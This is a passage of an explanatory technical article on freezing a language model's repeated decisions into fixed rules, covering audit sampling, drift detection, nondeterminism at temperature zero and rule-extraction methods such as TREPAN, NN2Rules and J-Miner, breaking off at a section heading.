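# Freezing model judgments into fixed rules and detecting when they go stale

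## What it means to replace a model's judgment with a fixed rule

Many organisations use large language models to make the same small decision thousands of times, such as whether to approve a claim, which team should get a support ticket, or whether a database field holds personal data. The model processes each case from scratch. In many cases, though, the answer depends on two or three plain facts, and a few lines of ordinary code could give it just as well. Freezing a judgment means writing that code, using it for the cases it fits, and keeping the model for the others. Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks in the 1990s. A frozen rule can go stale because it stays the same while customers, company policy and the model itself keep changing.

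Take an invented online shop that gets 10,000 refund requests a day. A language model decides each one from the amount, the number of days since purchase, the product type and a reason that the customer types in. Going back through the records, the shop's engineers find that the model almost always approves requests under $40 that arrive within 30 days of purchase. Say it does so 99 times in 100. About 6,000 requests a day fit that description, so the engineers write a rule:

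> If the amount is under $40 and the purchase was at most 30 days ago, approve.

The rule takes over the 6,000 requests and the model keeps the other 4,000.

The model is the *teacher*, whose judgments the rule is meant to reproduce. The two-condition test is a *frozen rule*, a fixed, versioned decision procedure that gives the same output for the same input and runs without the teacher. *Coverage*, the share of incoming cases that some frozen rule decides, is 60%. The remaining cases go to the *fallback*, which here is the same model but could be a different model or a clerk. The rule gives no answer for a $300 request, so the request goes to the fallback rather than being rejected.

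The same split can happen inside a single conversation. In a customer-service example from *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a small controller program reads each customer message. If the facts so far determine the next reply, the controller sends it without calling the model. It passes questions outside the script, such as where to find a setting, to the model, and can take over again on the next turn. The model writes one of the conversation's five replies. Because the model handles whatever the rules don't cover, the rules can stay few and simple.

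*Drift* is a change over time in the incoming cases, in the correct answers or in the teacher. For example, the shop's customers might work out that $39 claims go through unread, management might cut the return window to 14 days, or the model's provider might replace the model. The text of the rule stays the same. A *stale rule* is one that was good enough when it went live but that drift has since made inadequate or unnecessary. The shop can then *hand back* some or all of the rule's cases to the fallback. For instance, it might hand back only electronics and let the rule keep deciding clothes. *Retirement* means taking the rule out of use altogether.

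### The cycle

Replacing a model's judgment with a fixed rule follows a set order: judge, record, extract, test, promote, monitor, hand back. Meta (2026) described a working version of this process in an engineering post. Its classifier decides what kind of data a field or table holds, which determines what privacy controls enforce. A field's name alone is unreliable, because a field called "age" may hold a person's age or the time that a cache keeps an entry. Versioned rules handle about 85% of requests, and a language model handles the rest.

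At first the model judges every request. The shop records each request with the model's answer and the versions of the model and prompt that produced it. Meta also stores the evidence behind each decision and any rule that matched. Extracting a rule then means finding a pattern in these records that is simple enough to write down. An algorithm can search for the pattern, or a language model can propose it.

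Testing involves two measures that are easy to confuse. *Fidelity* is the share of cases on which the rule gives the teacher's answer. *Accuracy* is the share on which a decision matches the correct answer, regardless of the teacher's answer. Measuring accuracy requires *reference labels*, which are answers that people have reviewed and that the shop keeps separate from the model's outputs. Meta's engineers learned why this separation matters when they scored an optimisation run against the same model's earlier labels. The run appeared to improve, but a comparison with the human-reviewed labels showed that the classifier had moved away from the policy it was supposed to follow.

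A candidate rule that does well on past cases then runs in *shadow mode*, where it receives live cases and the system logs its answers without acting on them. In this phase, one broad rule at Meta raised coverage but caught a smaller share of the items in a sensitive class. The team narrowed the rule before letting it decide any cases. *Promotion* puts a rule into live use once it has passed its tests. At Meta, a person must approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data.

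The 6,000 requests no longer go to the model, so the shop loses most of its information just when it needs to start monitoring. One remedy is an *audit sample*, in which the shop draws, say, 100 of the rule's decisions each day and has a model or a clerk judge them again. Meta samples its served decisions nightly. If the sample reveals problems, the shop hands cases back to the fallback and uses its new judgments to build a better rule.

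### Near relatives of a frozen rule

A cached answer is the simplest of these. A cache stores the model's answer to a request and returns it when the identical request comes again, which rarely happens when customers type their own reasons. The refund rule also decides requests that nobody has sent before. *RuleChef* (2026), a system in which a language model writes rules for processing text, includes the instruction "GENERALIZE, DON'T MEMORIZE" in its prompt. Generalising adds risk because a rule can make mistakes that the model never made, while a cache can only repeat the model's own.

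The shop could instead train a smaller neural network on the teacher's recorded decisions. If it kept the network's weights, ran them on its own machines and made sure the arithmetic came out the same each time, the network would technically meet the definition above. In practice, though, nobody can read the network's conditions, and it returns an answer whether the request is for $12 or $3,000, unless someone sets a confidence threshold and sends cases below it to the fallback.

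Such thresholds can be weak. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares decision models, which are cheaper and faster, with language-model judges. On one of four test panels, a decision model's confidence was almost useless for predicting its errors, scoring 0.52 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The language models would not have been an independent check either. On the cases this decision model got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 46.7% of the time, compared with the 25.6% expected if the errors had been unrelated. If the small network is a fine-tuned version of a hosted model, it may also have a limited life, since OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models.

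A rule that someone writes by hand from policy may be identical to the refund rule, but the authority behind it is different. If the shop's written policy promises a refund on anything under $40 within 30 days, that policy is the standard for the handwritten rule, and no teacher is needed. The refund rule was derived from the model's decisions, so it may be a policy that no manager chose.

When a written policy determines the answer, coding it directly can be more accurate than asking a model to apply it. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested this on the task of picking the scenario in a clinical guideline that fits a patient. Code that executed the guideline's rules agreed exactly with the reference in 79.9% of cases. The best language-model set-up reached 59.5%, although its prompt contained the guideline's entry rules. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably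 help the models.

### Why temperature zero does not freeze a model

The most tempting alternative to a fixed rule is to keep the model and turn off its randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it scores every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, so the same request should produce the same decision.

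It often does, but two things get in the way. One is that computers add numbers with finite precision, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. A busy server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that the shape of the batch affects that order. The model's scores then shift slightly. If two tokens were nearly tied, the shift can change which one wins, and the text continues from there. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the computation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch, because customers do not choose which batch their request lands in. The research company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), considers varying server load the main reason that nearly all hosted models give varying output.

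*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that outputs for the same request can diverge even when it runs alone rather than in a batch, depending on how much earlier computation the server reused from its cache. The paper also cites work in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

Numerical noise probably matters little for the shop's easy requests. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that the variation remaining at temperature zero is limited to the few items on which a model's top two options are nearly tied. In the shop, those are mostly the borderline requests, which the rule leaves to the model anyway. Numerical noise is therefore a fairly weak reason to freeze the 6,000.

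The better reason is that the shop does not control the model. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on October 7, 2026 and again on November 24. On September 25 it fixed a fault in how two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, encoded images. It kept the models' names and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. Although the fix was an improvement, a shop that used one of these models to judge photographs of damaged goods could have got different decisions on the same photographs afterwards. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may also put a new version behind an old name without telling customers. Cohere, another provider, lets customers fix a "seed" so that the model's random choices repeat, but cautions that updates to the model may invalidate it.

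Requesting a dated model version helps only until the provider retires it. OpenAI is shutting down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice. Anthropic gave users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months' notice, from September 30 to November 30, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The temperature setting is also going away. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and setting one on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Anthropic had already warned in an older edition of its documentation that at temperature zero "the results will not be fully deterministic".

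A shop that ran an open model on its own machines would not depend on a provider, and some serving software has a deterministic mode meant to remove the variation caused by batching requests together. The model could then be as repeatable as a fixed rule, but each request would still require a model call, and nobody could inspect the model to find the boundary between approval and refusal.

### What freezing buys and what it costs

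In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for screening startup founders as short Python expressions. Earlier systems had the model apply each rule to each founder, so checking whether 4,500 founders had ever grown a company past 200 employees took 4,500 model calls. Code checks the employment record instead, so the number of model calls is the same for 1,000 founders as for 100,000. Fixed rules are also faster. Meta's rules return a result in milliseconds, while its model takes seconds and uses roughly 400 times as much computing power.

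A fixed rule can also be inspected. Mahesh and colleagues note that when a rule gives an odd result, an engineer can read the code, change it and run it again. Meta's engineers once worked out exactly why a field had received its label, using the stored evidence and the versions in force when it was labeled, without running the model again. The refund shop could do the same for a customer who complains. It could also lower the limit from $40 to $30 and know beforehand which requests would go back to the model.

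The rule has these advantages because it uses less of the input. The amount and date are already in the order record, while the typed reason needs interpretation. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a project that made this distinction for each field. Engineers had asked a model to turn factory shift logs into structured summaries. Every output was well-formed, but none contained all the required sections. The engineers then checked each summary field and found that over half had values already in the log. Ordinary software now copies those fields, and the model handles only those that need judgment. With some further repairs, every summary in a test on 15 synthetic logs was complete.

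By that test, the model should judge the reason for a refund, but the refund rule ignores it. A customer who returns a $25 phone charger and writes that it caught fire gets the money at once, and nobody reads the explanation. The shop can add checks that send a request to the fallback if it mentions fire or injury, or if it is the customer's fourth in a month, but these checks catch only the kinds of unusual request that their author thought of.

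*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system with the same blind spot. The Chinese logistics company SF Express used 1,193 lines of Python rules to audit decisions about liability for damaged parcels. One rule approves every case that the others leave unresolved and attaches a stock reason, however unusual the case is. On average, this worked better than sending unresolved cases to a language model, which lowered accuracy by between 1.0 and 4.3 percentage points because the model rejected too many. But average accuracy over thousands of parcels is little guide to how well the rule handles unusual cases.

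The SF Express rules also show that repeatable decisions can be wrong. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) treats whether a model gives the same answer again and whether that answer is right as separate questions. A frozen rule guarantees only that the answer will be the same. Zha and colleagues measured the SF Express rules' accuracy at 77% to 80% on three sets of cases. On the set held out for testing, the rules scored 77.3%, while approving every case, which is just as repeatable, scored 76.6%. The rules did catch some of the cases that deserved rejection, which blanket approval cannot do. Even these figures may overstate the rules' accuracy, since the auditors who supplied the correct answers had seen the system's recommendation first.

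In the refund shop, the model used to reject about 60 of the 6,000 small requests each day, and the rule approves them. If the model was right to reject them, the shop now grants about 22,000 bad refunds a year. Even a rule that matched the model perfectly would repeat the model's mistakes. If the policy excludes downloaded software but the model has been approving refunds for it, the rule will approve every matching request, whereas the model might occasionally have rejected one by chance. Once somebody notices the mistake, though, adding one condition on product type to the rule corrects every later case.

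## Extracting rules from a trained model

The refund shop's engineers found their rule by going through old records. The pattern was easy to see because it had only two conditions and a 99% approval rate. A model that weighs twenty features produces patterns that nobody would spot by eye, and researchers have long written algorithms to find them. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first such algorithm for neural networks to 1988.

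These algorithms are of two main kinds. *Pedagogical* methods treat the model as a black box. They send it inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the pairs. *Decompositional* methods use the model's internal structure. Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. A decompositional method works out a rule for each neuron, then combines these rules to link the network's inputs to its output.

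The choice of extraction method often depends on access to the model. Some methods only need to query it, but others read its internals, which requires a copy of its weights. A company that pays to use a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have one. Network depth also limits the choice, since El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most published methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers of neurons between input and output.

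### TREPAN: questioning the network

A decision tree sends each case through a series of branching tests, from the top down to a *leaf*, which holds the answer. Ordinary algorithms grow the tree from a fixed set of examples, so they have less data for choosing the lower tests. Splitting 303 patients evenly four times leaves about 19 in each branch.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) got around this shortage by using the trained network as an *oracle*, something that can label any case on request. Its algorithm, TREPAN, generates new cases wherever the tree needs them and has the network label them.

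TREPAN starts by replacing the labels on the training examples with the network's own answers, mistakes included. It then grows the tree one test at a time, always at the leaf where there is most to gain. The score for a leaf is

> reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the tree's fidelity to the network on those cases. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.02. A leaf that receives 10% and matches on 60% scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands the smaller leaf first.

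Before choosing a test for a leaf, TREPAN generates enough cases to bring the leaf to at least 1,000 examples. Each generated case must satisfy every test on the path from the root to that leaf. For example, at a refund tree's leaf for amounts under $40, TREPAN would draw an amount below $40, then pick the product type, number of days and other features at random, each according to how often its values occur in the training data.

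The tests have the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions". For example, a test might require at least two of these: the amount is under $40, the purchase was in the last 30 days, the customer has had no earlier refund. Writing this with "and" and "or" takes three combinations, and "at least five of ten" takes 252. TREPAN begins with the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then adds conditions one by one, keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, for as long as the separation improves.

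The algorithm stops splitting a leaf when the leaf's cases almost certainly share one answer. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives a formula by which 52 unanimous answers from the network are enough for 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases at a leaf get the same answer. The user also limits the size of the whole tree, and in the 1995 experiments the limit was 15 tests.

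Those experiments covered four tasks. The table compares the network, the extracted tree, and a tree that C4.5, a standard algorithm of the time, learned directly from the training examples. All figures are for held-out test cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
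| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were small, averaging nine to twelve tests. On the promoter task, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network, which can happen when the network is wrong in some of the cases where they disagree. Since there were only two possible answers, the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on roughly 6% of cases, and the reverse on roughly 9%.

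In his thesis, Craven ran a refined version of TREPAN on six tasks, with fidelity between 89.1% and 96.8%, and then removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Growing the tree in best-first order made almost no difference to fidelity. Realistic sampling mattered more, as fidelity fell clearly on three of the six tasks when TREPAN drew its invented cases evenly from all possible values, ignoring how common each value was.

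On one task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, TREPAN did considerably better when it used only real examples and no invented ones. Many of the features in that task depend on one another, but TREPAN draws features more or less separately, so the invented cases were misleading. The refund shop would have the same problem with invented cases such as $900 socks. It could easily avoid this by using real, unlabeled cases as the queries, an option Craven mentions, because it receives 10,000 of them a day.

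Craven also extracted a tree from a network that controlled elevators by deciding whether each car should stop at the next floor or continue. A tree with only four tests matched the network about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreements occurred when the network rated the two actions almost equally, so by the network's estimate the choice made little difference. Craven suggested adding a third answer, "either", for such situations. In a system with a fallback, the rule could reasonably pass these cases to it.

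### Drawing cases that reach a leaf

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) also treats the model as a black box, but it accounts for how the features vary together. Its algorithm fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data. In the refund shop, one cluster might be cheap clothes returned within a week, and another might be expensive electronics returned late. Sampling from these clusters would produce far fewer unrealistic combinations, such as $900 socks.

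To split a leaf, the algorithm draws new cases that would reach it, labels them with the model, and tries every feature and threshold to find the test that best separates the labels. Each of the two new leaves takes the majority label of the cases on its side.

The method improves on the *born-again tree*, an algorithm from 1996, in how it draws cases. The born-again tree draws from the whole distribution and throws away cases that don't reach the leaf. If one case in a thousand reaches it, 20,000 draws leave 20 usable cases. Bastani and colleagues cut off each bell curve at the leaf's boundaries and draw from what is left, so every draw is usable.

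Here is one split for the refund shop, with invented numbers. Suppose the tree has already split on time since purchase, and 80% of all requests fall in the leaf for 30 days or less. The algorithm draws 800 requests that reach this leaf. The model approves 680 of them and rejects 120. The algorithm measures how mixed these answers are with *Gini impurity*, which for two answers with shares *p* and *q* is

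> 1 − p² − q²

Impurity is 0 when all the answers agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. At this leaf it is 1 − 0.85² − 0.15² = 0.255. The gain from a test is 0.255 minus the average impurity of the two sides, weighted by their size.

| Candidate test | Requests that pass | Requests that fail | Average impurity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount under $40 | 600, of which 99% approved (impurity 0.020) | 200, of which 43% approved (0.490) | 0.137 | 0.118 |
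| Product is electronics | 200, of which 70% approved (0.420) | 600, of which 90% approved (0.180) | 0.240 | 0.015 |

To compare splits at different leaves, the algorithm also multiplies each gain by the share of all cases that reach the leaf. With a share of 0.8, the gains become 0.094 and 0.012. The amount has by far the larger gain, so the algorithm splits on it. The resulting leaf, under $40 and within 30 days, is the rule that the engineers found by hand.

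The other new leaf shows the risk of using a whole tree as a frozen rule. The model approves 43% of the larger requests, but the tree would reject all of them because "reject" is the majority answer. The shop can leave that leaf out of the rule and send those requests to the fallback.

#### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the tree their procedure extracts converges to T*, the tree of the same size that it would build with unlimited data. For any small ε and δ, a large enough sample ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree gives the same answer as T* on at least 1 − ε of cases. They assume that the distribution of cases is smooth and bounded, and that no two candidate splits tie exactly. They don't say how large the sample has to be.

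The theorem is about how close the extracted tree is to T*, and T* may be a poor copy of the model. For example, a model might approve a request when the dollar amount plus the number of days is under 60. On a chart of amount against days, that boundary is a diagonal line. Each test in the tree uses only one feature, so the tree can only approximate the line with steps. More samples improve the placement of the steps, but a tree of fixed size can't add more steps.

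T* is also not always the best tree of its size, because the procedure is greedy and picks each split for its immediate gain. For example, a model might approve sealed electronics and opened clothes but reject opened electronics and sealed clothes, with all four groups equally common. Splitting on either product type or whether the package is open leaves both sides half approved and half rejected. If no other feature helps, the algorithm finds no split with any gain and stops with a single leaf that matches the model half the time, even though a tree with three tests would match it perfectly.

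#### How close the trees came

The experiments compared the extracted trees with trees from CART, another standard algorithm, which doesn't generate new cases. For most classification tasks, the paper measures fidelity by F1 score rather than by the share of matching answers. The F1 score balances missed positives against false positives and is 1 for a perfect match. For numerical outputs, the paper uses mean squared error, where lower is better.

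| Task | Model | Measure of match | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
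| Car fuel economy | Random forest | Squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Car fuel economy | Neural network | Squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Random forest | Squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Neural network | Squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Mountain car (control) | Control policy | Matching answers | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pendulum (control) | Control policy | Squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

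The extracted tree matched the model more closely in all twelve comparisons, though often only slightly. The largest gain in F1 was on the prostate data, which has only 97 patients. This fits the method's purpose, since invented cases should help most where real ones are scarce.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm finds the same tree each time it runs. They extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. With 20,000 samples the average was 0.67, against 0.25 for born-again trees. With 2,000 samples it was 0.52 against 0.22. So even with the better method and 20,000 samples, about a third of the tests changed between extractions from the same model. A team that extracts its rules again every month should therefore expect the text of the rules to change, and shouldn't take that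 alone as a sign of drift.

Reading the diabetes trees revealed a flaw in the model. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the model predicted a lower risk for those who also had a condition such as a fungal nail infection. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known link to diabetes. The likely reason was that the patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on lowering their risk. A tree frozen from this model would have the same flaw, but someone reading it could delete the branch.

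### Exact rules, and how many it takes

The internal route can produce rules that match the network on every possible input, which querying can't do. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this for small networks whose inputs are all categories, such as color or size. The method relies on the most common type of neuron, the ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Within any region of inputs where the same neurons are active, the whole network is therefore a linear formula.

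They illustrate this with a toy network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. Its two hidden neurons each output 1 if the tomato is red and either medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The final neuron adds the two outputs, subtracts 1 and answers "ripe" if the result is not negative. A red tomato that is medium or big gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and every other tomato gives −1. The network is therefore exactly equivalent to the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and at least medium.

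NN2Rules carries out this analysis layer by layer. It lists the input conditions under which each neuron in the first layer is active, combines these lists to get the conditions for the next layer, and continues to the output. Fidelity is 100% by construction. The cost is the length of the list. The networks in the experiments had only nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next, and this is how many rules it took to describe when they answer yes:

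| Task | Rules in the full list | Rules after pruning | Fidelity after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

For the income task, the full list of rules is about seven times longer than a list of the 1,793 distinct positive examples in the training data. This is partly because the method always considers features in a fixed order, which breaks some broad rules into many narrow ones.

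Pruning removes every rule that no training example satisfies. On the income task, this cut more than 95% of the rules and lowered fidelity by less than one point, but it still left 553 rules, too many for anyone to read with much care. Even short lists can be hard to interpret. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of a rule list applied to a certain patient. Only 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about a decision tree.

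Lal and Mithal consider exactness especially useful for debugging, because an exact list reproduces the network's mistakes, which lets engineers trace them. A team that plans to use the rules would rather not have the mistakes. The pruned nursery list matched the network on 98.5% of all test cases but on only 53.1% of those the network got wrong. Since there were two possible answers, the list was right on the other 46.9%. But it must have made new mistakes elsewhere, because its overall accuracy was 98.5%, slightly below the network's 98.8%.

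Exact extraction seems infeasible for a language model. A network with only nine hidden neurons and nine input features already produced thousands of rules, and a typed refund reason can vary far more than a choice from a short menu. Any method that uses a language model's internals can therefore only produce approximate rules.

### J-Miner: reading variables from a language model

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts that kind of approximation from language models given extra training, or *fine-tuning*, on a single classification task, such as detecting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm. Most of the experiments use a small open model with 0.8 billion parameters as the teacher.

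As a language model reads a message, it computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token at each layer. J-Miner translates each hidden state into scores over the model's vocabulary with a technique called the Jacobian lens, and keeps the three top-scoring words. It pools these across the message into a set of active words, and treats each word as a yes-or-no variable. A word can be active without appearing in the text. For example, in a tweet complaining that a *Twilight* film was "soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was active at "soooo".

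J-Miner then ranks the variables by the gap between how often each is active in the two classes. If "click" were active in 90% of the messages the teacher labels as spam and in 5% of the others, the gap would be 0.85. The paper proves that, when both classes count equally, the best rule using one variable matches the teacher on ½ + ½ × gap of the cases, or 92.5% in this example. The method keeps the 16 variables with the largest gaps, excluding rare words and class names.

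The last step fits a rule to the teacher's answers. The rule can be a Boolean expression, which joins up to five conditions with "and" and "or", or a scorecard. A scorecard starts from a set value, adds a positive or negative weight for each active variable, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. For the *Twilight* tweet, "amazing" raised the score, but "bad" and "worse" together lowered it by more, so the rule's output matched the teacher's answer, "negative".

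Across six tasks with two possible answers, a scorecard with one variable matched the teacher on 76.7% of test cases on average, and one with 16 variables matched on 88.8%. A scorecard built the same way from 16 words that occur in the text matched on 71.7%, so most of the improvement comes from looking inside the model. Results varied widely by task. With 16 variables, the scorecard matched the teacher on 98.3% of test cases for spam and 75.0% for sarcasm. The Boolean expressions averaged about 86%.

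Some evidence suggests that the variables reflect what drives the teacher's answers. Gao and colleagues deleted the words behind the most influential variable in each message and checked whether the teacher's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. For toxic comments it did so 59% of the time, compared with 38% when they deleted the same number of words at random. This evidence is not decisive, and deleting a word can change several variables at once.

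#### How often the rule copies the teacher's errors

Across the six tasks, the teacher was wrong on 281 test cases. The 16-variable scorecards repeated 66.2% of these errors and gave the right answer on the rest. They agreed with the teacher 88.8% of the time overall, so they copied its correct judgments more reliably than its errors.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the scorecards copy the teacher's errors because they are fitted to its answers. They kept the same variables and refitted the weights to the correct answers. This hardly helped, perhaps because the variables themselves come from the teacher, or because the same messages are hard for any simple rule. The new scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the errors. Scorecards built from words in the text repeated 50.9%, but they were also much worse at matching the teacher in general.

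#### Running the rule without the teacher

The rule can't yet replace the teacher, because its 16 variables come only from the teacher's hidden states. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a separate *reader*, a neural network with 33 million parameters that predicts the variables from the text. The rule stays the same and takes these predictions as its inputs. They trained one version of the reader only to predict the variables, and another to learn from the teacher's final answers as well.

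| What makes the decision | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Scorecard with variables from the teacher | 88.8% |
| Scorecard with variables from the reader | 91.1% |
| Scorecard with variables from a reader also trained on the teacher's answers | 93.3% |
| Network of the same size, no scorecard | 92.8% |

The scorecard matched the teacher more closely when its inputs were less accurate. The reader got all 16 variables right on fewer than a fifth of the messages and averaged about four errors per message. When those errors changed the score, they moved it toward the teacher's answer 86% of the time in the first version and 91% in the second. On the *Twilight* tweet, the first reader missed "amazing" and switched on seven extra negative variables, which took the score from about −2.3 to −8.8. The reader seems to partly learn the verdict and then report variables that support it.

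That makes it doubtful whether the result still counts as a fixed rule. Formally it can, as can any small network with fixed weights and repeatable arithmetic. It also takes much less compute to run than the teacher, with about one twenty-fourth as many parameters.

The scorecard system, however, lacks most of what makes the refund rule easy to manage, such as a condition anyone can check, like whether an order was for less than $40. Nobody can check whether "worse" should be active for a given message, and the reader may have switched it on because the message sounded negative overall. An engineer who changed the weight on "worse" could not predict which decisions would change without running the system on a set of messages. In practice the system is a small neural network with a readable last step, and it needs the same safeguards as any other small network. The ordinary network of the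 same size had about the same fidelity without a scorecard, with no significant difference on any task.

### Why not train a readable model directly?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks extracting rules from an opaque model is usually a mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a readable copy of such a model must be wrong about it somewhere, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. On this view, the shop should learn its rule directly from correct decisions instead of from the model's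 judgments.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to frozen rules. Rudin mainly objects to separate explanations of an opaque model that still makes the decisions. Such an explanation may misstate why someone was turned down. A frozen rule makes the decision itself, so its text accurately describes how the decision was made, even if the rule is a bad one.

Bastani and colleagues hold that using a readable model often means giving up accuracy, which Rudin disputes. The TREPAN results seem to support extraction. The extracted trees beat directly trained ones on all four tasks, and on five of six in later experiments. But Craven chose those tasks because neural networks did better on them than tree algorithms, and the competing algorithms date from the early 1990s. In Lal and Mithal's experiments, directly trained trees came within 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points of the network's accuracy on all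 four tasks. For data of that kind, Rudin's advice to try the direct method first and extract only if it falls clearly short looks sound.

The best reply is that training directly requires correct answers, and many organisations have few of them. The refund shop gets 10,000 model decisions a day but might have only 500 requests that a clerk has reviewed. Craven pointed to a similar imbalance in molecular biology, where DNA sequences were abundant but scientists knew what only some of them did. If the shop trains a readable model on the teacher's decisions because it has no other labels, it is already doing extraction.

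How much the teacher's labels add depends on what the shop wants to learn. The shop may well be able to choose between a $30 limit and a $40 limit using 500 reviewed requests, without the teacher's labels. Finding exceptions takes far more data. About 300 of the 500 requests would fall under the refund rule, and if clerks rejected 1% of those, the shop would have only three rejections to learn from. The teacher's decisions include about 60 such rejections a day. A clerk could review those 60 in an afternoon and see which ones share a good reason, such as a product type that the policy excludes. The clerk would also have to review a random sample of approvals to find refunds that the teacher wrongly approved.

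## Rules written by a language model

All the extraction methods above start from the teacher's answers or its internals. With a language model, a more direct method is to ask it to write the rule as a few lines of code or logic.

The content of the rule depends on the information the model is given. If the refund shop supplies only the names of the fields in an order record, the model has to rely on its general knowledge of how shops handle refunds. The shop could also supply a few hundred labeled requests, then tell the model which ones the rule gets wrong. Or it could supply its written refund policy and ask the model to translate it into code.

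A rule written by a language model copies the model's judgments on individual requests only if the labels are the model's own past answers. In the four studies below, the labels or the text came from elsewhere. The model's role was more to write the rule than to supply the answers it was meant to reproduce, and none of the studies measures fidelity to the model's judgments. The relevant questions are therefore how accurate each rule is and who or what supplied the correct answers.

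### General knowledge, arranged by statistics

In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, the names and types of the columns in a dataset, but no records. They asked it for single-condition rules, such as "glucose under 140", each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. The model proposed 10 or 15 rules per dataset.

An ordinary program then arranged the rules in a small decision tree, using a handful of labeled examples. At each branching point it tried the rules with the highest confidence first and picked the one that left the labels least mixed, measured by Gini impurity. It moved on to lower-confidence rules only if none of these helped. The paper's worked example has four patients, two of them with diabetes. Testing for a body mass index under 30 separates one patient without diabetes from the other three, which lowers the average impurity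 from 0.5 to 0.33.

In the last step, the model reads the conditions leading to each leaf and gives a probability for each answer. If it gives more than 0.7 to an answer other than the leaf's current one, the program changes the leaf to that answer. This step comes closest to freezing a judgment, though the model judges a type of patient, not a particular one. The rest of the tree freezes general knowledge about which features matter and where the thresholds lie.

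With two labeled examples per class, the trees averaged 75.3% accuracy over eight datasets, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, averaged 67.6%. Trees that the model built entirely by reasoning averaged 63.4%, which supports using statistics to arrange the tree. The test sets had at most 100 cases each. The advantage over logistic regression also shrank with more labeled examples. With 48 examples, logistic regression was ahead on a dataset of nursery-school applications, at 85.5% against 84.0%.

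Qiu and colleagues also checked how much the models depend on column names by having four models classify cases directly, with and without the names and the task description. Hiding both lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 20 percentage points on average. A shop with column names like "flag_7" should therefore expect much less from this method. Even with clear column names, the model can't infer from general knowledge that this particular shop allows 30 days.

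### Hypotheses about founders

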